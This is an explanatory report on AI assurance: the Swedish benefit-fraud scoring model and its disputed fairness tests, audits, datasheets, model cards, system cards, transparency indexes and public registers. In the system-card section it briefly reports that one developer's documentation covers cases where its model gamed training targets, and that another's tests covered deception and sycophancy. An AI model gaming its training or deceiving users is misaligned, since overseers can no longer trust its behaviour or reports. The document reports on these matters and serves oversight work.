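# AI assurance: how independent audits, ethics committees, model cards, datasheets and public registers work together

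## What AI assurance is and what it needs beyond a list of risks

AI assurance means checking a claim about an AI system against evidence and stated criteria, then reporting the result to people who must decide whether to rely on the system. The claim may be that a hiring tool treats men and women alike, or that a medical program finds the tumours its maker says it finds. The idea comes from accounting, where an outside accountant examines a company's figures so that investors need not take the directors' word for them. Any such check also depends on the developer's documents, public lists of systems in use, committees that approve or refuse projects, standards, regulators and courts. Together, the checks and these supports are called an assurance ecosystem.

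Organisations often start with a list of what could go wrong. They need one, but an organisation can have a correct list and still run a harmful system for years, as happened in Sweden.

### A fraud score in Sweden

From 2013, Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to give benefit applicants a risk score. One of its models covered the allowance for parents who stay home from work with a sick child. The agency automatically sent the highest scorers to fraud investigators. According to Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024), the investigators assumed criminal intent from the start and could search social media accounts, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours. Some parents went without money for basics while they were investigated, and did not know that an algorithm had selected them.

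Lighthouse Reports (2024), a newsroom that investigated the system with the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, documented three earlier warnings about the risks. In 2016 a Swedish committee on personal integrity described the practice as "citizen profiling" and warned of extreme risks. In 2018 the agency's supervisor, the Inspectorate for Social Security, analysed the model's choices and concluded that it did not treat applicants equally. In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal. The agency rejected the inspectorate's conclusion, disputed its method and kept using the system.

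Journalists later got the dataset from the inspectorate, after the agency had refused to give them the same file. It covers 6,129 people under investigation in 2017, of whom the agency had drawn 1,047 at random and the model had picked the other 5,082. The random sample makes it possible to estimate how often each group makes mistakes on its applications. Women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Lighthouse Reports calculated that, among people who had made no mistake, the model flagged those with a foreign background 2.4 times as often as those with a Swedish one, and people without a degree more than three times as often as graduates. These figures are for one model in one year. The agency has refused to release later tests, so nobody outside it knows whether the model got better or worse.

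Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025, after the journalists' articles, and the agency took the model out of use that summer. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the scoring had been lawful, explaining in *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) that the processing it had meant to examine had stopped. The agency had always maintained that the system complied with Swedish law and that selection was no disadvantage, since a human investigator made the final decision. It told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that it had withdrawn the profile to check its compliance with the EU's new AI regulation.

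The withdrawal came nine years after the first of these warnings. People who had no control over the system found the fault, and those in control did not accept their finding.

### The five elements of assurance

The Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020), the British version of the international standard for assurance work outside ordinary financial audit, describes an engagement in which a practitioner gathers "sufficient appropriate evidence" to express a conclusion. That conclusion must raise the confidence of someone other than the party responsible for what is being examined. Assurance of an AI system therefore needs five elements: a claim, criteria, evidence, an assessor, and someone who relies on the result. Accountants divide the elements slightly differently (a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion), but the content is the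 same.

In the Swedish case, the claim was that the model treated applicants equally. The evidence was the file of 6,129 cases, the assessor was the inspectorate, and applicants and the wider public had reason to rely on the answer. The dispute was over the criteria for judging the claim.

The inspectorate compared each group's share of the mistakes that the model caught with its share of the mistakes in the random sample. The agency replied that it was unclear whether this was an accepted way of testing equal treatment, and later designed its own procedure. In the first step, a group fails only if its share of the people the model selects is double or half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. That tolerance would let the model select nearly four times as many women as men. A group that fails goes to a second step, which compares its share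 of those selected with its share of those whom the model selected correctly, and allows a gap of 10 percentage points. If the group fails again, a unit in the legal department decides whether the agency may use the model anyway. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through the first two steps. Only the university-educated failed the first, because the model had halved their share, and they passed the second. The agency's procedure would therefore have cleared the model for use on the same data that led the inspectorate to find unequal treatment.

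Measures of fairness can conflict, so bad faith is too simple an explanation for all of this. Measured by the proportion of flagged people who had in fact made a mistake, the model was 1.2 times *more* accurate for people with a foreign background than for others. A government that mainly wants to catch errors has some reason to prefer that measure, but under many conditions no model can satisfy it and also produce equal rates of false accusation. Somebody has to choose between the two, preferably before seeing the results. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It is hard to call a threshold neutral when the party being examined set it for itself and it allows a ratio of almost four to one.

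Conclusions also differ in their level of assurance, or how strong they are. Under the accounting standard, "reasonable" assurance means that the practitioner has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion directly. For "limited" assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. A reader who mistakes limited assurance for reasonable assurance will trust the system more than the evidence warrants.

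### Kinds of check, and who does the checking

People use "assessment", "evaluation" and "audit" almost interchangeably, which causes trouble because the activities produce different results. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, published in 2021 by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), clarifies many of the terms. It describes a risk assessment as a search for things that might disrupt the business carrying it out, such as damage to its reputation. A separate impact assessment covers effects on equality or human rights. A company could therefore complete a careful risk assessment that hardly considers the people its system scores.

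An evaluation measures how a system performs, for example its error rate for each group, but need not judge the result. An audit systematically compares such measurements and other evidence with criteria and reports a conclusion. In certification, an independent body attests that a product, person or organisation has met a standard. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it, and it may include testing, inspection and certification. The CDEI warned against certifying anything that has no standard, because the certificate then rests on opinion and may give false confidence.

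Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) define the terms differently in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "audit" for a mostly retrospective and somewhat punitive examination of a system's outcomes, and "assurance" for constructive work on both process and outcomes throughout the system's life. They still count audits as a major element of assurance.

The other distinction concerns who does the checking. In a first-party check the organisation examines itself; in a second-party check its customer or contractor does so; a third party is independent of both. (Kim and colleagues use "third-party" more loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. On that reading a colleague from another department might qualify.)

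Self-assessment has advantages. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) noted in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that insiders already have the relevant material and that internal methods are more mature than external ones. It also took seriously the worry that firms would examine themselves less rigorously if they had to publish the results. But it concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. Insiders may go easier on themselves, and they tend not to publish what they find. In February 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions found statistically significant disparities in a model that vetted benefit payments for fraud, across every protected characteristic it analysed. The public learned of this because the Public Law Project, a campaigning organisation, obtained the assessment under freedom of information rules.

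### What must exist besides the list of risks

First, an assessor needs records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses "auditability" to mean the properties that let an outsider examine a system: traceable data, logs, and documentation of its development and use. Developers working on several fast-moving projects often regard this paperwork as optional, but nobody can reconstruct it well afterwards. The inspectorate had a baseline for comparison only because the Swedish agency had investigated a random sample and kept the outcomes.

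Assurance also needs criteria, which are often missing even when there is goodwill. When the Netherlands Court of Audit decided to examine government algorithms, it found that the government had no framework of basic requirements for them. It developed one in consultation with government organisations, then applied it in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022).

Records and criteria are of little use to an assessor who has no access to the system. The Swedish agency withheld its code and the model's input variables, saying that fraudsters would exploit them, and once refused to release figures it had already published in its annual reports. The concern about fraud has some basis, as do companies' fears for their trade secrets. These concerns justify withholding material from the public, but not from an assessor who can examine it under a duty of secrecy.

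Assessors must be independent and competent, but it is often hard to find people who are both, because those who know a system best tend to work for its maker. Assessors need to understand statistics, law and the setting in which the system operates, so the work usually requires a team. Accreditation, in which a recognised body attests that a certifier is fit to certify, is one way of "checking the checkers", as the CDEI put it.

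Someone must also have the power to act on a finding. Inside an organisation, the NTIA recommended that this be a sufficiently empowered decision-maker with no direct part in developing or running the system. Outside the organisation, it is a regulator or a court. When a finding is bad, the owner must repair or suspend the system and tell the people it has wronged. Sweden's record on this is poor well beyond one model. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency. The agencies seldom based their preventive measures on any analysis of discrimination risks in their own operations, and none of the complaints to the Equality Ombudsman about ethnic discrimination in agencies' decisions had led to any consequences for the agencies. People who do not know that a model selected them cannot complain about it.

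Five instruments supply parts of all this, and each works partly on what the others produce:

- A datasheet records why and how someone made a dataset, what it contains and what others should use it for.
- A model card sets out a trained model's intended uses, its performance by group or condition, and its limits.
- A transparency register lets outsiders find out which systems an organisation uses.
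- An ethics committee reviews a project or policy and advises on, or decides, whether it may proceed.
- An independent audit tests claims about the system against evidence and reports a conclusion.

### From company accounts to AI

AI assurance takes its three-party structure from financial audit, and its practice of testing and certifying products before sale from product safety. The CDEI's roadmap of December 2021 brought the two traditions together for AI. It said organisations must find out whether a system deserves trust (an information problem) and pass the evidence on in a form that others can use (a communication problem). Solving both produces "justified trust", as opposed to trust in a bad system or suspicion of a good one. The CDEI named six areas for work: demand for assurance, a market of providers, standards, a profession, regulation and independent research. The CDEI hoped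 Britain would have a thriving assurance ecosystem within five years, by December 2026.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the AI assurance market, with about £1 billion in value added. It also acknowledged that the quality of what these companies sold was unclear and that technical standards were still developing, and it proposed to start by building a profession. The market has therefore grown faster than anyone's ability to tell good assurance from bad, as one would expect from the oldest criticism of auditing.

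### The objection that assurance is a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made that criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread through much of British public life. Power argued that auditors can rarely observe the work itself, so they examine the systems an organisation uses to control it. The organisation responds by producing the controls and records that auditors know how to examine. The auditors approve these and outsiders are reassured, but the underlying work may be no better than before. After a scandal, people blame the particular audit and call for more auditing. Power had earlier described audit as "an active process of making things auditable", a phrase that Verma and colleagues quote.

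AI assurance could likewise produce complete templates, committee minutes and a certificate for a model that nobody has tested on the people it affects. The Swedish agency's fairness procedure, with thresholds generous enough to pass the disputed model, comes close. The CDEI observed that much early demand for assurance came from worry about reputation, which encourages firms to commission checks that make them look good. It also noted that mature assurance ecosystems fail. Volkswagen programmed its cars to give false emissions figures in tests, and credit rating agencies gave their top grade to mortgage securities that turned out nearly worthless.

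Whether a check decays into ritual depends on its design. The risk is greatest when the assessor looks at paperwork instead of outcomes, when the organisation being assessed chooses the criteria, and when a bad result stays private or has no consequences. People can change each of these conditions. A pilot in Amsterdam shows that a check can produce an unwelcome result. The city's welfare department spent heavily on following the recommended practices for a fraud model, then tested it on live applications and found that it was still neither fair nor effective, according to reporting published by the Pulitzer Center.

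The reply seems right, but it concedes much of Power's argument. An organisation under examination has most reason to resist outcome testing, outside criteria and real penalties, so these are unlikely to appear unless a law or a determined customer requires them. Sweden's inspectorate had the first two. It tested outcomes by a standard the agency had not chosen, and it reached an unwelcome conclusion in 2018. The agency went on using machine learning to select parents for investigation until 2025.

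## Datasheets, model cards and system cards

To test a claim about an AI system, an assessor needs the claim and the records behind it, both of which usually come from the organisation being assessed. Since 2018, researchers and companies have developed three standard documents for this purpose: datasheets for datasets, model cards for trained models, and system cards for whole released products, including their safety tests and safeguards. Developers write most of these documents voluntarily, although the EU's AI Act requires some documentation and some US states require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks.

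### Datasheets

Electronic components come with a datasheet that gives their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses, so that an engineer can judge whether a part suits a circuit. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposed the same for the data used to train models. A flaw in a dataset can affect any system built with it. One of the paper's examples was commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Three such products were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong up to 33% of the time on darker-skinned women.

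The people who make the dataset write the datasheet. They should read every question before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans, and then answer each group of questions as they reach that stage of the work. There are seven groups:

| Group | What the makers explain |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why they made the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid |
| Composition | What each record represents, how many there are, whether they fairly represent some larger set, what errors they contain, which groups of people appear, and whether anyone could identify individuals |
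| Collection process | How and when they obtained the data, how they drew any sample, whom they employed and at what pay, whether anyone reviewed the ethics, and whether the people concerned knew and consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What they removed, altered or labelled, and whether they kept the raw data |
| Uses | What others have done with the data, and what they should and should not do with it |
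| Distribution | Who can get the dataset, and on what terms |
| Maintenance | Who corrects and updates it, and how to reach them |

A datasheet's main readers are people deciding whether to use the dataset. Gebru and colleagues also had in mind policymakers, consumer advocates and the people whose data is in the dataset. They worded the datasheet questions to discourage yes-or-no answers.

The sampling question would have mattered in Sweden, where the file on benefit applicants mixed a random sample with people the model had picked. Someone new to the data who treated it as one sample would misjudge how often each group makes mistakes. A line under "collection process" saying how people were selected would prevent that error.

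Gebru and colleagues cautioned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, since nobody has checked its claims. They also did not want software to fill it in, because they expected much of the benefit to come from the dataset's makers stopping to think.

### Model cards

Developers used to compare models mainly by their overall score on a test set. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, wanted each released model to come with one or two pages that a buyer, a programmer or a regulator could read before relying on it. Whoever releases the model writes the card, which has nine sections:

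1. *Model details*: the developer, date, version, type of model, licence and a contact address.
2. *Intended use*: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
3. *Factors*: whatever might change the model's performance, such as the group a person belongs to, the camera or the lighting.
4. *Metrics*: how the developer measured performance, and the score at which the model says yes or no.
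5. *Evaluation data*: the datasets behind the test results, and why the developer chose them.
6. *Training data*: the same for the data from which the model learned.
7. *Quantitative analyses*: the results, for each factor and for combinations of factors.
8. *Ethical considerations*: sensitive data, foreseeable harms and what the developer did about them.
9. *Caveats and recommendations*: anything else a user ought to know.

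A model card's out-of-scope entry is inspired by warning labels on food and toys. It might warn against using the model on very short texts, or on colour photographs if the model was trained only on black-and-white ones.

Disclosure of training data has been a weakness of model cards from the start. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that a company might be unable to describe its data, and in that case asked for a minimum, such as how the data are distributed across groups. They also did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods. A developer can therefore follow the model card template and still withhold most of what a datasheet would contain.

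"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also suggests that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. This was optimistic, because they would first need to know which model had affected them, and the Swedish parents did not know that a model had selected them at all.

### Why a card splits results by group

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 people, 900 from a majority group and 100 from a minority. The model gets 2% of the majority wrong, which is 18 people, and 20% of the minority, which is 20 people. It makes 38 mistakes in total, more than half of them on the minority group, for an overall error rate of 3.8%. A reader who sees only the overall rate will think the model fairly accurate, although it is wrong about one minority member in five.

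The overall error rate also doesn't show which group a repair has helped. If the developer halves the majority's error rate, the overall rate drops to 2.9% and the minority gains nothing. If the developer halves the minority's error rate instead, the overall rate drops to 2.8%, which is almost the same.

Breaking down results by one characteristic at a time may still miss discrimination. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of refusing to hire Black women. The judges reasoned that the company employed many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. Separate figures for sex and race would have looked acceptable, and only figures for the two combined would have shown that Black women had no chance of a job.

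Finer splits produce smaller groups, which makes the error rates less certain. With 20 errors among 100 people, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 13% and 29%. If the developer looks at 20 older women within that group and finds 12 errors, the plausible range is roughly 39% to 78%. That is high enough to justify concern but too wide to compare two models. Someone must also know each person's race or sex, which raises questions about privacy and who assigns the labels. Mitchell and colleagues recommended using either labels that people had chosen for themselves or labels clearly marked as somebody else's perception. Where neither was possible, they suggested datasets of public figures whose identities are publicly known.

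### From model cards to system cards

The two example cards in the original proposal covered a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Each model has one task, so its developer can count the errors and sort them by group. That is harder for a chatbot, which has no single task. The company offering the chatbot also adds standing instructions, filters and often tools such as web search, so two products built on the same model can behave quite differently. A card about the model alone would not show the difference.

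Developers therefore began to write much longer documents about the whole product. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, and developers now normally publish a similar document with a major release. Some companies still call theirs a model card, so readers can't rely on the title to tell what a document covers.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents that five leading developers had published for their models by late 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, which covered biological and cyber risks, deception, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Several outside organisations had also tried to make the model misbehave. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 went into the most detail on the system as a whole, including the risks of letting the model act on its own, cases where it gamed its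 training targets, attempts to interpret its internal workings, and an assessment of its welfare. Google's document for Gemini 3 covered training data, architecture, sustainability and severe risks. xAI concentrated on what Grok 4.1 refuses to do and how well it resists manipulation. Meta gave more space to Llama 4's environmental footprint, its safeguards and how others can adapt it.

Researchers invented the model card to report results by group, but none of these summaries presents such results prominently. The scoring scheme of Mamirov and colleagues also gives fairness and bias tests only 3 points out of 100, compared with 5 for cyber risk and 5 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A reason for the shift is that a model that helped someone make a weapon would endanger every group. But an employer who builds a tool for sorting job applications on the same model still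 needs a table of results by group.

### How complete the documents are

Most of the evidence on completeness comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. The site shows a text file from each model's folder under the label "Model Card". *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) noted that the site did not check the file's contents when a developer published a model, so even a two-line file counted as a card.

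Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the whole site as it stood on 1 October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, or 43%. Those models drew 90.5% of all downloads, so most of the undocumented ones were obscure. The cards themselves were lopsided:

| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded models' cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
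| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues detected sections by keyword, which shows that a section exists but not how good it is. When they sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic, they found that only 27% of those sections reported results. That is about 4% of all cards, though the method may have missed numbers in tables. The results tended to be averages over a whole test set, the kind of figure that is misleading in the example of the 1,000 people.

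Manual review produced similar results. In *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023) read a random sample of 378 model cards from July 2022 and found that only one (0.3%) had a section on ethical considerations. Datasets were documented less often than models, with only 28% having any documentation. Hugging Face enforced a standard set of headings for dataset cards, but many developers left the sections empty. In a sample of 321 dataset cards, only 17% had anything under the heading on how the dataset was made, 9% had anything on what to consider before using it, and 12% identified the people who had labelled the data.

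A larger share of models on Hugging Face now have cards. Bajcsy and Keyrouz (*Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, 2026) counted 2,305,649 models there in December 2025, of which 753,881 (33%) had no card, down from 57% in 2022. But they also found that the two most common words in nearly 1.6 million cards were "information" and "needed", very probably because Hugging Face's blank template prints "More Information Needed" wherever a developer has entered nothing. This suggests that part of the increase comes from cards that developers left incomplete.

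Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 cards in 2025 and found far higher rates of disclosure than Liang and colleagues had. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. The two studies are hard to compare, so the higher rates may not reflect progress. The 2025 sample was small and deliberately spanned many kinds of model, and a passing mention was enough for a topic to count as present. The more useful finding is how inconsistent the cards were. They used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model, so a buyer or regulator comparing models has to look for the same fact in a different place each time.

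### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For the largest companies there is a yearly score. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products rest. It has 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information that a company either discloses or does not. They cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, reported an average of about 41 points out of 100, after 58 the year before. The three editions differ in more than their results:

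| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Public material that the researchers found | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Company reports for 7, the researchers' own search for 6 | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method, which let companies earn points for adding new information to their reports. They did so for 16.6 indicators on average. This added to public knowledge, but the companies disclosed the information because they had been sent a questionnaire.

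The average score fell in 2025 for several reasons. Newcomers such as xAI, which scored 14, pulled it down. The researchers also rewrote many indicators to require more specific facts, and six companies did not supply a report. Among companies scored in both years, Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The revised indicators could account for the smallest of these drops. Mistral's drop coincided with a change in source, from a report it supplied to information the researchers found themselves. Meta's drop is the hardest to attribute to changes in method, because Meta supplied a report in both years and still lost half its score.

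Some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. The exact size of the overall decline means little, but the gaps in disclosure are a firmer finding. Companies remained most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects that use has. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

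A high score also depends on what the scorer looks for. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models vote on how fully each developer's public documents covered a list weighted heavily towards safety tests. xAI scored around 80%, near the top, but in the Transparency Index it shared last place with the image company Midjourney. The two rankings can both hold because a company can write at length about what its model refuses to do and disclose almost nothing about where the data came from. A customer who hears that a developer's documentation is "80% complete" should ask which items were on the list.

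### What the documents change

Even a complete document may not change anyone's behaviour, and few researchers have tested whether it does. The best experiment on datasheets, in Karen Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), involved only 23 machine learning engineers. Boyd gave them a fictional assignment for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to use face recognition to spot repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. Each engineer received 171 photographs, which Boyd had selected so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet that described this imbalance and included a warning that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to the photographs' publication. All the engineers then thought aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned the work.

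Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. Gebru and colleagues hoped for a difference in this direction, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in five. The timing may also have affected the results, because Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were on many people's minds.

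The recordings are more persuasive than the count. Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet without being told to, and four noticed their first problem while reading it. One joked as he read the questions until he learned that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, and then said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

When Boyd interviewed the engineers afterwards, all 12 of those without a datasheet could name an ethical problem, though five did so only when she asked directly. This counts against datasheets, or at least against relying on them alone, because a manager who asks the question might get much of the same benefit. Engineers who noticed a problem also disagreed about what to do. Some wanted to collect more photographs, while others considered darkening the skin in the existing ones. Too few reached a decision for Boyd to say whether the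 datasheet improved their choices.

Prompting the people who write model cards also seems to help. Bhat and colleagues built a tool that reminds data scientists about the sections of a model card as they program. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, those with the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns and the context in which they were developing the model. The study did not follow participants into their ordinary jobs, where deadlines limit the time for documentation.

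The largest test of model cards took place on Hugging Face. Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models with little or no documentation, and one of the team wrote a detailed card for each. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after, using 92 similar models they left alone as a comparison group. For the 16 models in the second batch, downloads rose by 29%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 48%, while the comparison group did not change significantly. For the 26 in the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group, so the larger batch showed no effect. The researchers suggest that the American Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect, which is possible but hard to establish afterwards.

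Even a clear result would not have shown whether cards improve safety. A good card should dissuade people from downloading a model that does not suit their purpose, but the experiment counted those decisions as failures. Other attempts to link documentation to popularity have found little evidence of a connection. Bajcsy and Keyrouz measured how closely cards matched a draft standard and found weak correlations with downloads in two samples (0.31 and 0.33) and none among the most popular models. So developers cannot count on a thorough card to attract users. No study discussed here measured whether documented models harmed fewer people once they were in use.

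### Models that other people adapt

Documentation is especially important for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. After release, the original developer can no longer see or control what people do with the model, and the model card may be the only information the next developer has.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had information specifically about safety. This appears to be a great improvement on 2022, at least for the most popular models. Chae and colleagues nonetheless argue that the cards fail people who build on the models, in two ways.

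The safety statements are too vague to act on. Someone adapting a model who reads only that it "may generate harmful content" cannot tell which tests the developer ran, how the model failed, or what it took to break its safeguards. They need the original tests so they can rerun them and check whether retraining has weakened a safeguard.

The cards also leave out which other models the developer used in training. Developers often train one model on text that another wrote, or use one to grade another's answers, and both practices can pass habits from one model to another. A company that adapts the resulting model cannot tell where its way of refusing requests came from, or which faults it may have inherited. Chae and colleagues propose a "safety card" that would name the models and synthetic data behind each release, explain how the developer trained the model to behave, and report safety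 tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

Chae and colleagues do not think better information is enough, because a card can warn of dangerous uses without prohibiting them. An acceptable use policy lists prohibited uses, but only 21.2% of the 500 models had one. Many models also come with a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use them for any purpose. A developer who attaches such a licence has given up the right to enforce a separate list of prohibited uses. Chae and colleagues want new licences that include the restrictions.

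Their account of the problem is stronger than their proposed solution. The evidence on cards rests largely on counting safety-related keywords, which cannot distinguish a serious discussion from a passing mention, but the two gaps they identify are real obstacles for anyone adapting a model. A licence is hard to enforce because, as they concede, the original developer usually cannot practically find out what thousands of strangers have done with a downloaded file. The terms also will not deter people who intend harm.

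### Cards drafted by language models, and a draft standard

Language models can now do some of the dull work of writing documentation. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested two ways of using them on 48 models from Hugging Face. In one, a language model rearranged existing cards under the headings that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. It did this well, typically losing 4.5% of the individual facts and putting the wrong content in only 1.9% of the sections. Rearranging cards this way would ease the problem of the same section having 97 different names.

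In the other use, the language model wrote a card from scratch, given the documented model's files and any published paper. Of the 48 drafts, 26 were entirely correct, and the others typically had one inaccurate section. The drafts came closest to the human originals on plain facts and did less well on caveats and recommendations. Papers were by far the most useful source. Toma and colleagues had selected popular models with long, careful cards, so a draft for an obscure model with no paper would probably be worse.

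Gebru and colleagues would object that a machine-written document defeats the purpose, since nobody has stopped to think. The objection is strongest for intended uses, risks and limitations, where writing the section means making a decision, and much weaker for facts that software can record automatically. In 2022, 639 cards had an environmental section, and automated tools that built the model and wrote part of the card produced 542 of those sections. Most of them would probably not exist without the tools. A language model can summarise the tests that a developer ran, but it cannot supply results by group if nobody measured them.

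A common standard would help both the people and the AI systems that write this documentation. Working through a consortium, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has prepared a "zero draft", an early text meant to give formal standards bodies a head start. The September 2025 version contains one template for documenting datasets and another for models, and NIST plans to pass the work on to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

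Current practice falls short of this. Bajcsy and Keyrouz looked for cards with at least one heading that roughly matched the model template, which is a very lenient test. By one of their measures, 54% of the most popular models passed, against 35% of a more typical sample. They worry that a standard that takes years to agree will be out of date by the time it is published, and they propose regular revisions based on what developers actually write, with people reviewing the changes. The worry is reasonable, but such revisions need care because developers write readily about training and rarely about limitations. A template that followed their habits would gradually drop the sections that outsiders need most.

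### Are self-written documents just marketing?

There is a good case for being sceptical of these cards. The developer chooses the tests, runs them, writes up the results and publishes them on launch day. A developer can also produce a respectable card without any new evidence. The cards for the 42 models averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, which leaves no time for testing. Limitations sections can serve the developer more than the reader. In the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not meant for production use. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies disclose enough to avoid an embarrassing rank and have little reason to go further.

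A written claim gives an auditor something to test. If a company promises that its model "performs well for everyone", nobody can prove it wrong. But if the model card reports that version 2.1 wrongly flags no more than 3% of people in any of six named groups, at a stated threshold and on a stated dataset, an outsider with access can repeat the measurement, and the company cannot change the measure after seeing the result. The Swedish agency had made no such commitment, so when the inspectorate found unequal treatment, the agency could dispute the inspectorate's method and later design its own.

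Very few published claims are that precise. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 test results for 5,816 models, taken from company announcements, leaderboards and papers. For 96.5% of the results, the report left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same result, the outsiders supplied those settings 16.6% of the time and the developers never did. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. A single unrepeatable number from the developer is therefore weak evidence, even if the developer is honest.

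The reply to the sceptic holds when a claim names the version, the data, the measure and the settings, but Reuel and colleagues show that developers rarely write such claims. A developer can also avoid the test by leaving the number out. A required template makes that harder, because the omission shows up as a blank or an awkward "no", like the answer that unsettled the engineer in Boyd's experiment. Someone still has to notice the omission and be able to demand the missing figure.

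## Public registers of AI systems

People can't request documents about a system they don't know exists. A transparency register addresses this problem by listing systems publicly, with a standard entry for each. From such a register, the Swedish parents might at least have learned that a model was scoring people like them.

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first well-known registers in September 2020, and the Dutch government launched a national one in December 2022. According to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), the national register followed the childcare benefits scandal, in which algorithms were central to picking out supposed fraudsters and thousands of people were falsely accused. Registers outside government are much rarer. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported in *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands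 must improve* (2025) that it was often unclear how organisations in housing, health care, education and finance used algorithms.

### From a system to an entry

An organisation first decides which of its systems to include in its register. British central government bodies review all their algorithmic tools and publish a record for some of them. According to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a tool needs a record if it has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or deals directly with the public. A chatbot on a government website therefore needs a record, but a program that sorts staff emails does not.

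The Dutch sort their systems by risk. Category A is for high-risk systems, category B for other "impactful" algorithms, and category C for anything else that an organisation chooses to publish. The register takes in simple programs as well as AI, because a fixed set of rules can also wrongly stop somebody's benefit. (The EU's separate database of high-risk AI systems is narrower.)

The organisation that uses the system normally writes the entry. At the Dutch infrastructure ministry, staff select and categorise the algorithms, then draft, check and publish the descriptions. The organisation knows what it does with a system's output, but it may know little about how a product it bought works. The British government revised its template in May 2025 partly to suit off-the-shelf tools and models trained by others.

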